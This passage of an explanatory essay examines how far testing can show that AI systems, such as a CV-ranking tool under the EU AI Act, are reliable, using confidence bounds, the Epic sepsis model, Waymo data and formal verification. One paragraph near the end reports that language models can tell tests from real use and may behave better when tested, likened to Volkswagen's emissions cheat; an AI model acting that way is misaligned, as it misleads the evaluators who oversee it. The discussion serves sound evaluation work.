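The failure rate for some applicants can be much higher than the overall bound. Suppose 5 per cent of applicants, or 10,000 a year, studied in a country where CVs follow an unusual template. A random sample of 3,000 applications will include about 150 from this group. If the tool handles all 150 correctly, the upper confidence bound on the group's failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/150), or close to 2 per cent.

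A failure rate of 2 per cent among 10,000 applicants is 200 failures. All 200 failures that the clean test leaves possible could therefore fall on this group, and none on the other 190,000 applicants. If only a quarter of the group were qualified, the tool would wrongly reject 200 of 2,500 qualified people, or 8 per cent. The company could still truthfully report that it had found no errors in any group.

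The 150 cases alone don't rule out a rate of 1 in 60 for these CVs. An engineer might argue that there is no reason to expect a much higher rate for them, because the tool reads them with the same software as all the others. The engineer may be right, and knowledge of how the tool works is legitimate evidence, but the argument relies on that knowledge as well as the test.

To get the group's bound down to 1 in 1,000, the company needs 2,995 applications from that group. Random sampling would produce that many only after about 60,000 applications, so collecting them deliberately is much cheaper. The company must then give them less weight when it calculates the overall rate, because they make up a larger share of the test than of real applications.

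The company can't do this for every group. The 200 combinations of sex, age, country of education and CV layout mentioned earlier would need 599,000 test applications, about three years' worth. It has to choose a few groups in which failures seem likely or would be especially harmful, and the number of test cases from any group it doesn't think of will be left to chance.

### Why the threshold must come before the test

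The consumer's risk of 5 per cent applies to one test of one version. Suppose the company has 20 versions of its tool, each with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, and wants a rate below that. It tests each version on a fresh sample of 2,995 applications. Each version has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck. The chance that none passes is 0.95^20, or 36 per cent, so the chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent. If the company sells that version and files only its report, an assessor will see a perfect result and have no way of knowing about the other 19 tests.

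The company could correct for this by making each test stricter. With 20 tests, limiting each test's chance of a false pass to 0.25 per cent keeps the overall chance just under 5 per cent. Each version would then have to handle 5,989 applications without failure, about twice as many as before. The correction works only if the company counts all its tests, including the failed ones.

A threshold chosen after the test causes a similar problem. If 3,000 applications produce four failures, the upper confidence bound is about 1 in 330. The company might then decide that 1 in 300 is an appropriate threshold. The bound would still be correct, but passing would mean nothing, because the company would have chosen a threshold to fit whatever result it got. For the same reason, the company also has to define failure before the test.

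Reusing test cases can also make a tool look more reliable than it is, even when everyone is honest. Suppose the tool fails on six of 3,000 applications. The engineers study the six CVs, change the text reader, run the same 3,000 again and find no failures. The change may have corrected a general fault, or it may only have made those six CVs work. In the worst case, the failure rate on new applications is still about 1 in 500, or 400 failures a year, although applying the formula to the second run would give at most 200.

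The formula fails here because the engineers already knew the cases when they built the new version. It can also fail gradually, even if they never look at individual CVs. If they try dozens of versions on the same test set and keep the one that scores best, they partly select for luck on those CVs.

A repair can also introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make a system, and that the only way to regain confidence seems to be a long run without a failure caused by the repair. The company therefore needs to keep some applications that the engineers have never seen, and to test the final version on a fresh set. If a clean test takes 500 hours of work and the company releases a new text reader every month, there will soon be pressure to reuse the previous month's set.

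### Error bars for language models

Many providers will build such tools on large language models, and the usual way of reporting results for these models works badly when failures are rare. Researchers commonly take the share of correct answers, θ, and calculate a standard error of √(θ(1 − θ)/N), where N is the number of questions. They then draw an error bar that extends 1.96 standard errors on each side. When the model answers every question correctly, θ is 1 and the error bar has no width, so if a tool handled 3,000 applications without an error, the formula would imply that it never fails.

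Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show this happening on a real benchmark of 20 questions about using software tools. The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the large-sample formula. Bowyer and colleagues also simulated 80,000 small tests with known true accuracy. With 100 questions, error bars that should have contained the true value 95 per cent of the time did so only 92.5 per cent of the time.

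For simple tests they recommend either the Wilson interval, an older formula that keeps a sensible width when accuracy is near 0 or 100 per cent, or a Bayesian calculation that starts by treating all accuracies as equally likely. For a test without failures, the Bayesian method gives almost the same upper bound on the failure rate as the rule of three would for a test with one more case. A provider that reports such a bound is therefore not being unusually cautious.

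The paper's title warns about tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, but the usual formula for uncertainty is also unreliable on larger tests with very few failures. If a system processes 3,000 applications with no failures, the formula is useless because it estimates uncertainty from the observed failures and so gives a margin of error of zero.

Related test cases are a more serious problem. Suppose the company can find only 300 suitable CVs and makes ten variants of each by changing the name and the job titles. It now has 3,000 files, but if the tool reads the original layout correctly, it will probably read all ten variants correctly. In the extreme case, the tool reads either all the variants of a CV correctly or none of them, and the company has only 300 independent cases. The bound is then 1 in 100, which would allow 2,000 failures a year.

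*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured this effect with school mathematics problems generated from templates. A small language model answered sets of 100 problems. When each problem came from a different template, the score varied between sets with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. When the 100 problems were ten variants each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. Error bars that treated the problems as independent stayed about the same width, so with ten templates the supposed 95 per cent intervals contained the true score only about half the time.

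Survey statisticians have long measured this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases from each source and ρ is how alike those cases are, from 0 for unrelated cases to 1 for cases that always give the same result. Qiu estimated ρ at about 0.74 for the mathematics templates. With ten variants of each, the design effect is 7.7, so 100 problems provide about as much information as 13 independent ones.

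The effect can be much weaker. For programming tasks from the same software project, ρ was typically about 0.03. CV variants may not behave like mathematics problems, but the company can run a small pilot to find out. Qiu's results suggest running the pilot on separate data, because a test with very few sources contains too little information about how much the sources differ. Collecting another 300 real CVs may well be more useful than making another 3,000 variants.

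### One failure in a billion hours

A company can demonstrate a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 applications with a few months of work. For systems whose failure can kill, the required rates are often far lower. Littlewood and Strigini cite a requirement for civil aircraft of less than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of operation, although the requirement excluded software faults. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and an aircraft has many critical systems.

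By the rule of three, a test would need to run for 3 billion hours without failure to demonstrate a rate of at most one failure per billion hours. With one copy of the system, that would take about 340,000 years. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, unless there is strong evidence from elsewhere, a system must run for a billion hours without failure to justify even a 50% chance that it will run for the next billion without failure.

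Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion from a slightly different example, a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testing a single copy until it failed once would take about 1.14 million years on average. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years, and one failure gives only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

They also examined whether developers could demonstrate reliability faster by repairing each fault and using a model to extrapolate from the improvement. In their example, developers had to remove 23 faults before the model predicted an acceptable failure rate, and finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years.

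Littlewood and Strigini explain that reliability improves more slowly as testing continues because testers tend to find the faults that cause frequent failures first. The remaining faults cause failures less often, so each repair helps less. In data from one command and control system, nearly 12 times as much testing increased the time between failures less than fourfold. Data from some large systems suggested that about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation.

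Butler and Finelli allow for one exception. If a system receives inputs rarely in real use but testers can feed it new ones quickly, they can cover centuries of use in a manageable time. A system that receives one input a day, tested at ten inputs a second, would need about 1.3 years of testing instead of more than a million. This helps with the CV-ranking tool, because testers don't have to wait for real vacancies. But Butler and Finelli note that someone must also determine whether each answer is correct, which for CVs takes far longer than running the tool.

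Some high-risk systems under the AI Act need a failure rate closer to the aircraft's than to the hiring tool's. Suppose the maker of lift-door software wants to show that the doors close on a passenger less than once in 100 million operations. The maker would need to run 300 million operations without such a failure. With 100 test lifts, each opening and closing its doors 1,000 times a day, that would take about eight years, and the maker would have to start again after any substantial change to the software.

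### Driverless cars and 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, applied the zero-failure formula to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Their benchmark was the 2013 death rate on American roads, 1.09 per 100 million miles. To demonstrate with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars had a death rate no higher than that, developers would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

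If the cars did have fatal accidents, the test distances would be much longer. To estimate a death rate of that size to within 20 per cent, developers would need to observe about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles. For a good chance of showing that they were 20 per cent safer than human drivers, the cars would have to drive 11 billion miles, which would take the same fleet about 500 years. Less serious events are easier to assess because they are more frequent. For reported injuries, 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars matched the human rate.

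Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety before release by test driving alone. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Jones (2025) quotes Strigini as saying that this conclusion is right if accident-free driving is the only evidence. Strigini adds that the conclusion assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes.

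Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in American cities, has published results for 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver up to the end of June 2026, mostly by carrying passengers. It estimates that it had 55 fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, a reduction of 95 per cent. That implies about 58 such crashes for human drivers and three for Waymo.

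Three crashes are few enough for luck to matter, but the upper confidence bound for a count of three is about 7.8, still less than a seventh of 58. If the comparison with human drivers is fair, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The figures come from the company itself, but it bases its crash counts on federally required reports, has published its method in peer-reviewed journals and lets other researchers download the data.

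The results for deaths are much less certain. Waymo doesn't publish a separate count of fatal crashes in this comparison, and it says it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result. Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles is the distance needed to show that a fleet matches the benchmark of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles if there are no deaths. A single death would raise that distance to about 435 million miles.

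It can also be hard to decide which deaths to count. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026) reports an August crash in Dallas in which, according to police, a car hit a man and caused him to hit a Waymo in the opposite lane. Dallas isn't one of the five cities in the published comparison, but Waymo's method in that comparison counts crashes regardless of fault. A company that counted only deaths caused by its own software would probably leave this one out. Either rule is defensible if the company chooses it in advance, but one death changes the required distance by 160 million miles, so a choice made afterwards could decide the result.

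Waymo's figures combine many versions of its software, so they don't fully meet the assumption of an unchanged system. The company replies that dividing the miles by version would leave too few for reliable comparisons, and that recent driving accounts for much of the total. This is a good reason to use the combined figures to judge whether the service as a whole has reduced crashes, but a weaker reason to use them to judge a newly installed version. Waymo relies on a separate safety assessment before each release.

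The comparison also covers only surface streets, not freeways, and Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have pointed to the cars' restriction to pre-mapped urban roads. Averages can hide particular faults here too, as they can for groups of job applicants. In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several drove past ramp closures into construction sites, according to Miller (2026). Only a small part of all driving takes place in construction sites, so a fleet can handle them badly and still have a low overall crash rate.

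Waymo could collect this evidence only because it was allowed to carry passengers before the evidence existed. Under the AI Act, a provider must complete its conformity assessment before sale, when it has only its own tests and perhaps a trial. The provider of the CV-ranking tool could test it on 3,000 or even 30,000 applications. But if a product must not kill more than one person in 100 million miles, its maker will have to base most of its case on evidence other than a count of failures.

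## Why can a system pass its tests and still fail in use?

After 3,000 applications without a failure, the provider of the CV-ranking tool can put an upper bound of about 1 in 1,000 on its failure rate. The arithmetic is sound, but it rests on four conditions:

- the test cases come from the operational profile, which is the mix of cases the system meets in real use;
- the cases are independent of one another;
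- the people who label the test cases get the right answers;
- the system, and the way people use it, stays the same.

A provider can break any of these without noticing, and the test report will look no different.

### When the applications change

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases in the test and those in use. It can raise the failure rate even if the tool gets no worse. Suppose the tool fails at a fixed rate on each of three kinds of CV, and the company gains a new customer, a supermarket chain whose applicants often photograph their CVs with a phone.

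| Kind of CV | Failure rate | Share of the test | Share at the supermarket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed, one column | 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 70% |
| Typed, two columns | 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 10% |
| Photographed | 1 in 50 | 0% | 20% |
| All CVs | | about 1 in 5,300 | about 1 in 240 |

The tool's overall failure rate is the average of its failure rates for each kind of application, weighted by how common each kind is. With the mix in the test, the tool has a 57 per cent chance of processing 3,000 applications without a failure. With the supermarket's mix, it fails 22 times as often. If all 200,000 applications a year had that mix, it would wrongly reject about 830 people instead of 38.

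The company doesn't know these rates. The test contained no photographs, so it provides no information about how the tool handles them. If just 1 in 100 real applications is of a kind missing from the test, the tool could fail on all of them, which raises the bound on the overall failure rate from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 90. Testing ten times as many typed CVs would lower the bound only to about 1 in 99, while testing a few hundred photographs would help a great deal.

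The right answer can also change while the CVs stay the same. If a new law requires delivery drivers to hold an extra certificate, an applicant who qualified last year may not qualify now, and a tool that passed a test on last year's decisions will still apply the old rule.

### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known example of a system that did worse in use than its developer expected is a sepsis model used in American hospitals. Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. Epic, a large supplier of hospital record software, released the model in 2018 to score each patient's risk, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

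Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on their own hospital's records and published the results in 2021. The records covered 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019, according to a summary by the NHLBI, the US government's heart, lung and blood institute. At the alert threshold the researchers examined, the model flagged 33 per cent of patients with sepsis (its sensitivity), yet it raised an alert in 18 per cent of all stays.

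The usual summary measure for such a model is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic's documents reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63.

Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study. Part of the gap came from disagreement about what counts as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but objects that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which don't show when the illness began. The hospital wanted a different prediction from the one Epic had tested, so the study isn't purely a case of distribution shift.

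When other hospitals tested the model, its AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The lowest result is slightly worse than chance, and the highest equals Epic's best figure.

Epic has since replaced it with a second version, which *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* dates to November 2022. Each hospital trains this version on its own records, and it uses a clinical definition of sepsis instead of billing codes. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems.

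| Health system | AUROC | Score needed to catch 60% of cases | Share of flagged visits with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at every hospital, and the results agree fairly well with the 0.83 to 0.86 Epic had reported from three sites of its own. But the hospitals still differ a lot. If Michigan had used Emory's alert threshold of 37, it would have caught well under 60 per cent of its cases. Wong and colleagues suspect that the model is better at detecting infections patients arrive with than those that develop in hospital, which are more common in large referral centres.

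The 60 per cent figure also excludes patients who met the definition of sepsis before the model could produce a usable score. The researchers left them out because Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour if there is no blood count yet. These patients made up 30 per cent of sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as missed, the model caught about 42 per cent of cases there.

As of August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, by Epic's count. More than 100 organisations were still using the original, four years after the Michigan study.

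### Many patients, few hospitals

The 2026 study also shows how the second condition, independence, can fail in a large test. Michigan contributed 32,642 visits, enough to put the AUROC there between 0.81 and 0.83 with 95 per cent confidence. At MetroHealth, the AUROC was between 0.92 and 0.93. Each estimate is precise for its own hospitals, but Michigan's range would have been far too low as a prediction for MetroHealth.

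Predicting performance in a fifth health system depends more on knowing how health systems differ than on the number of patients studied, and the study has only four systems from which to judge those differences. The provider of the CV-ranking tool has the same problem if its 3,000 test applications come from six employers. Applications to one employer resemble one another, much as variants of one CV do, so the test shows how the tool performs for only six employers.

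Failures also cluster in use. If a university's careers office gives 500 graduates the same template and the tool can't read it, the tool may fail on all 500 in one spring. The average failure rate over ten years might still be within the bound.

### Medical devices recalled after clearance

Recalls of medical devices give a rough idea of how often AI products have problems after an official check. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, a 2025 study, looked at 903 devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had allowed on the market. Manufacturers had recalled 43 (4.8 per cent), half of those within about 1.2 years of the FDA's decision.

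Only 13 of the 43 recalled devices had a reported clinical performance study. Of those studies, one gave separate results for men and women, and two gave results by age. So for most of the devices, hospitals had no published data to check whether the test patients resembled their own.

A later cohort study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that missing information on clinical studies was among the strongest factors associated with a higher risk of recall. The link may not be causal, because careless manufacturers may be bad at both testing and design. A recall may also have nothing to do with the AI. The 4.8 per cent recall rate does not measure how many devices perform badly, because somebody has to notice a problem before a device is recalled.

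Some of these devices had also never passed a demanding test. Most AI devices reach the American market by showing "substantial equivalence" to an existing product, which doesn't require a new trial of their effect on patients. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* points out that the older product may also have had little testing. European rules differ, so the recall rate can't be applied to devices assessed under the AI Act.

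### Equal scores, different systems

Suppose the company trains its text reader twice on the same CVs, changing only the random numbers that training starts from. Both versions pass the test without a failure. One has learned to recognise columns by the white space between them, and the other by the vertical line that many templates print there. Every two-column CV in the test has both the space and the line. When a new template without the line becomes popular, the version that relies on the line starts mixing up jobs and dates. The company could not have known from the test results which version to sell.

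D'Amour and colleagues named this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). A training process is underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on the usual test but work differently inside. In their epidemic example, a fast-spreading disease with a short infectious period can produce the same curve in the first weeks as a slower one with a longer period. Models of the two diseases fit the early data equally well but forecast very different peaks.

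The researchers then trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random starting point. The copies' accuracy was almost identical on the standard test but varied more than ten times as much on pixelated versions of the pictures. Models that detect eye disease in retinal photographs showed a similar pattern when the photographs came from a type of camera absent from the training data.

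Copies of a model that score almost the same on one test can differ widely on another. In *BERTs of a Feather Do Not Generalize Together* (2020), McCoy, Min and Linzen trained 100 copies of a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All the copies scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on the ordinary test, but their scores ranged from 0 to 66 per cent on pairs of sentences that swapped subject and object, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor".

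Underspecification causes harm through distribution shift. If the test matched use, two copies with the same failure rate in testing would fail equally often in use, though perhaps on different people. Which copy is used would still matter to those people. In *Model Multiplicity* (2022), Black, Raghavan and Barocas discuss what follows when many equally accurate models exist. Rejection by one model can look arbitrary if another would have accepted the same person. But a developer may also be able to choose a model that discriminates less without giving up accuracy.

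The company can look for possible failures cheaply by training ten copies, running them all on 50,000 unlabelled CVs and studying the CVs on which they disagree. Nobody has to establish the right answers first. If five copies found eight years' experience in a group of scanned CVs and five found eight months, the engineers would know where to test next. The method misses any mistake that all ten copies make, so it can supplement a labelled test but not replace one.

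### Why wrong labels put a limit on the test

A test compares the system's answers with labels supplied by people, who sometimes make mistakes. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller estimated in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) that an average of at least 3.3 per cent of the labels in ten widely used test sets were wrong.

Suppose the company wants to show that its tool puts no more than 1 per cent of applicants on the wrong side of the cut-off, whatever the cause of the error. It has 10,000 labelled applications, and 3 per cent of the labels are wrong. Each applicant can only be above or below the cut-off, so the tool and the label disagree exactly when one of them is right and the other is wrong.

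If the tool agrees with every label, it is wrong wherever the label is wrong, so its true error rate is 3 per cent, three times the limit, despite a perfect score. A flawless tool would disagree with all 300 wrong labels and have a measured error rate of 3 per cent. In general, if the measured error rate is d and the share of wrong labels is w, the true error rate lies between |d − w| and d + w.

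| Disagreements in 10,000 applications | Measured error rate | Possible true error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 3% |
| 200 | 2% | 1% to 5% |
| 300 | 3% | 0% to 6% |
| 400 | 4% | 1% to 7% |

The top of the range is never below 3 per cent, so no result could establish an error rate of 1 per cent. A larger test with equally bad labels wouldn't help.

The company can correct for wrong labels if the tool's mistakes are independent of the labellers' mistakes. The tool's true error rate is then (d − w)/(1 − 2w), where d is the measured error rate and w is the share of labels that are wrong. If 3 per cent of the labels are wrong, a measured rate of 3.94 per cent means a true rate of 1 per cent. But the result is sensitive to w. If 2.5 per cent of the labels are wrong, the same measurement gives a true rate of 1.5 per cent. Independence is also doubtful, because a CV that confuses the tool is likely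 to confuse a tired person transcribing it.

Having a second person check every disagreement between tool and label is worth doing, but it misses the cases in which both are wrong in the same way. To find those, the company also has to recheck a random sample of cases in which tool and label agree, using a more careful method of labelling than the first. To put a bound of 1 in 1,000 on shared mistakes, it would need to check about 3,000 such cases and find none.

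Hospitals can't solve this just by being careful. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having a suspected infection only if staff had taken a culture and given antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody recognised or treated therefore counted as healthy. If the model also missed that patient, Wong and colleagues would have scored the model as correct.

### Recruiters, nurses and applicants react

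The people who work with a system affect how often its mistakes do harm. Suppose the CV-ranking tool wrongly puts 200 qualified applicants a year below the cut-off. In the first months, recruiters look through the lower part of the list and find half of them, so 100 are wrongly rejected. After a year of finding almost no one suitable there, they find only one in ten, and 180 are wrongly rejected. The combined failure rate of the software and the recruiters has nearly doubled, even though the software hasn't changed.

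Psychologists call this tendency automation bias. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) measured it by giving 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, and about 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figure fell from about 82 to about 46 per cent. Article 14 of the Act requires providers to enable the people overseeing a system to remain aware of this bias. Awareness may help a little, but the radiologists were misled even though they were experts and could see the mammograms themselves.

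People can also rely on a system too little. When the new sepsis model predicted 12 hours ahead, nurses and doctors would have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient about to develop sepsis. If they learn that nearly every alert is false, they may respond slowly to a true one, and a study of scores alone wouldn't detect this.

A system's outputs can change the data used to judge it. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, which are part of the 2026 study's definition of sepsis, and so make the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the model's accuracy, but they think the effect was limited because the number of sepsis cases didn't change significantly and the hospitals had already used alerts from the old model. The bias can also go the other way, because an alert that leads to early treatment and prevents sepsis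 counts as false.

In recruitment, applicants adapt to the screening tool. Once careers advisers work out which CVs it ranks highly, applicants will rewrite theirs, perhaps with an AI system that paraphrases the job description. The CVs the tool receives in its second year will then differ from those in the test, partly because of the tool.

### Tools built on general-purpose models

A recruitment tool of the kind Punzi and colleagues describe sends a prompt to an outside general-purpose model for each application. The prompt contains the provider's instructions, the employer's job description and the applicant's CV, but the provider controls only the instructions.

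Small changes to a prompt can affect a system's output more than they should. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), Sclar and colleagues varied only the formatting of prompts, such as spacing and punctuation, and one Llama 2 model's accuracy on the same task differed by up to 76 percentage points. That model is old now, and current ones are probably steadier, but a provider should check. For a system that screens CVs, it could rewrite one job description in 20 ways, keep the CVs the same, and count how many applicants move from one side of the cut-off to the other. An applicant would have reason to complain if they were above the cut-off when the employer asked for a "team player" and below it when the employer asked for someone "who works well with others".

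Free text also makes it hard even to describe the operational profile. A lift-door sensor has to detect little besides people, bags and prams, but a CV may contain poetry, three alphabets or a letter from a relative, and no list of categories will cover everything.

Test results apply only while the system stays the same, which a provider that rents its model may not be able to ensure. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared two versions of GPT-4. Its accuracy at judging whether a number is prime fell from 84 per cent in March 2023 to 51 per cent in June. After a change like that, the old test results no longer apply to the system in use. Providers can often ask for a fixed version of a model, though the supplier will eventually withdraw it. They can also run the same few hundred CVs through the system every night and compare the results with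 those from the night before.

Article 25(4), as rewritten in July 2026 by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), requires the provider and its supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model. But Article 25(4) doesn't mention advance notice of updates, so a provider has to negotiate for it, and a small software company may have little bargaining power with the maker of a leading model.

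Some models can also distinguish tests from real use. In 2025 Needham and colleagues found that leading models could do this from transcripts well above chance, though less well than people could. In 2026 evaluators continued to report models whose output during a test included a remark that it was probably a test. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, the results will overstate how well it behaves in use. Adding more cases of the same kind won't help, because they contain the same clues.

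Volkswagen engineers designed software for its diesel cars to recognise the official emissions test and reduce pollution properly only then. A language model may similarly learn to tell tests from real use during training, without anyone intending it. The risk seems small for reading CVs, since there is no obvious reason why a model would read dates more accurately in a test. It is greater when the test measures conduct, such as whether a system follows an instruction to discriminate. In both cases, real applications sent through the same channel as live ones make better tests than invented ones with names like "Jane Test".

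### What representative data can repair

Articles 9 and 10 of the Act address part of this. Article 10 requires data sets to reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which the provider intends the system to be used. If the company means to sell to supermarkets, its test data must therefore include CVs from supermarket applicants. The provider's data practices must also cover labelling, any gaps in the data and "the formulation of assumptions" about what the data measure. Having to state the assumption that billing codes show who had sepsis might have led the developer of the first sepsis model to reconsider it.

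A provider can also make its tests more representative of actual use by narrowing the intended purpose. It could sell the tool only for typed CVs in two languages and have it refuse photographs. The bound would then cover a smaller but known set of cases. This works if the software enforces the restriction. If only the manual mentions it, some employers will upload photographs anyway, and the provider has to consider that as foreseeable misuse.

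To find out whether the tool's failures mostly affect one ethnic group, the company needs to know which applicants belong to that group, and data protection law generally restricts using that information. The amendment moved the existing exception for providers of high-risk systems from Article 10 to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers. Both may now process sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but only exceptionally, where strictly necessary and with safeguards. A large employer could therefore check the tool on its own applicants, whose mix the provider may never have seen.

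Representative data can't fix a training process that produces different models with equal scores. It also can't include templates that nobody has designed yet or the recruiters who use the system.

### What a trial in real conditions can repair

A real-world trial can include them. Such trials were previously open only to systems with uses listed in Annex III. Since the amendment, Article 60 also covers AI in products listed in Section A of Annex I, such as lifts and medical devices. For cars, aircraft and other products in Section B, a new Article 60a lets each member state decide whether to allow trials. A state that allows them must first adopt a framework and notify the Commission, and the company must agree a plan with the authority. The purpose of these trials is to check the system against the requirements in Articles 8 to 15.

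The plan must include the trial's "geographical, population and temporal scope", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60*. An authority could then ask why a tool meant for all of Europe will be tried on graduates in one city. But it might not ask, and if it doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan is approved by default unless national law rules out tacit approval, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 60*. This is a law firm's copy of the original text, whose conditions still apply.

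The sample is less representative because applicants must agree to take part and can withdraw at any time without giving a reason. If a third of 3,000 applicants refuse, 2,000 results with no failures support an upper bound on the failure rate of only about 1 in 670, and only for the sort of people who agree to take part. Applicants who worry that software will misread their CVs may be the most likely to refuse, and also the most likely to have their CVs misread.

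The company also has to decide whether to run a silent trial, a live trial or both. In a silent trial, the tool ranks real applications but recruiters don't see the ranking. This tests the software on the real mix of cases without letting it influence the decisions used to judge it, but it can't show whether recruiters would rely on the ranking too much. In a live trial, recruiters see the ranking, so the company can observe how they use it, but their decisions are no longer independent evidence of who was qualified. Recruiters who know they are being watched may also check more carefully than they will a year later. A careful company would run a silent trial first and then a live one, and it has at most a year for both.

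A year is too short to test for rare failures. If the lift-door maker's 100 test lifts ran for six months without a failure, they would complete about 18 million operations, which supports an upper bound of 1 failure in 6 million. A full year without a failure would support about 1 in 12 million, still far short of the 1 in 100 million the maker wanted. If passengers count as subjects of the trial, each of them also has to consent before getting in.

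Companies that want guidance can apply to a regulatory sandbox, where they develop and test a system under an authority's supervision. Member states now have until 2 August 2027 to set one up, a year later than planned. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, doubts that many companies will find sandboxes attractive, partly because participants get no presumption of conformity. Real-world trials are voluntary too, so the provider of the CV-ranking tool can start selling it without having watched a recruiter use it.

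## Can mathematical proof or other evidence fill the gap that testing leaves?

A test of manageable size that finds no failures can support a failure rate of about 1 in 1,000 for the CV-ranking tool, but not the 1 in 100 million that the lift-door maker wanted. A mathematical proof can go further because it can cover every possible input. However, it covers only the property that someone has written down, and nobody knows how to write down the most important property of a hiring tool.

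### What a proof covers

In formal verification, an engineer states a property of a program as a theorem and proves it, usually with software that checks every step. One of the CV-ranking tool's safeguards is to leave a CV unranked if its dates conflict, so the engineer might try to prove that the tool never ranks a CV on which a job ends before it begins. A tester would check this on a few thousand CVs, while the engineer would reason from the code. If the ranking step can run only after the dates are compared, and the comparison blocks every CV with such a job, then the tool can never rank one.

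This holds whatever the text reader does, even if it is a neural network that nobody fully understands. But if it reads eight years as eight months, the dates as read don't conflict, so the proof doesn't apply.

Such proofs used to take an enormous amount of work. The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system, whose roughly 8,700 lines of code took about 20 person-years to verify. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with Theorem, another company.

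Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, explain how the method works:

1. Each library already has a small test program that feeds it random data to look for crashes.
2. Engineers compile the library and the test program together for a type of processor called RISC-V, with extra checks that turn any invalid use of memory into a crash.
3. Software generates the theorem, which is that the program ends normally for every input smaller than 64 megabytes.
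4. Claude writes a proof, typically about 600,000 lines long, and a separate program checks it. If Claude finds a bug, it repairs the library and proves the theorem for the repaired version.

Nobody has to read the 600,000 lines, because the checker rejects any invalid step. The project found hundreds of bugs, including some that random testing is unlikely to find because only inputs of tens of megabytes trigger them.

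One of the libraries is zlib, which unpacks compressed data and is common in software that opens PDFs. The provider of the CV-ranking tool may well depend on it. But the theorem covers only single-threaded programs on RISC-V processors, and the provider's servers probably use x86 processors. The restriction to RISC-V may not last. Eight days after Anthropic's report, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reported a machine-checked proof for a complete x86 program.

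Lim and colleagues are more concerned that the theorem covers only what the test program does with the library, which may be very little. In their example, a library returns data in pieces. The test program reads once and stops, and the proof that it never crashes is correct. But if another program reads 40 bytes of a 64-byte file and then requests 40 more, the library runs 16 bytes past the end. Across 29 of the libraries, the test programs used on average only 22 per cent of the functions. Lim and colleagues wrote broader test programs that use 89 per cent. These programs are harder to verify, and the team has published them as a challenge for others to prove.

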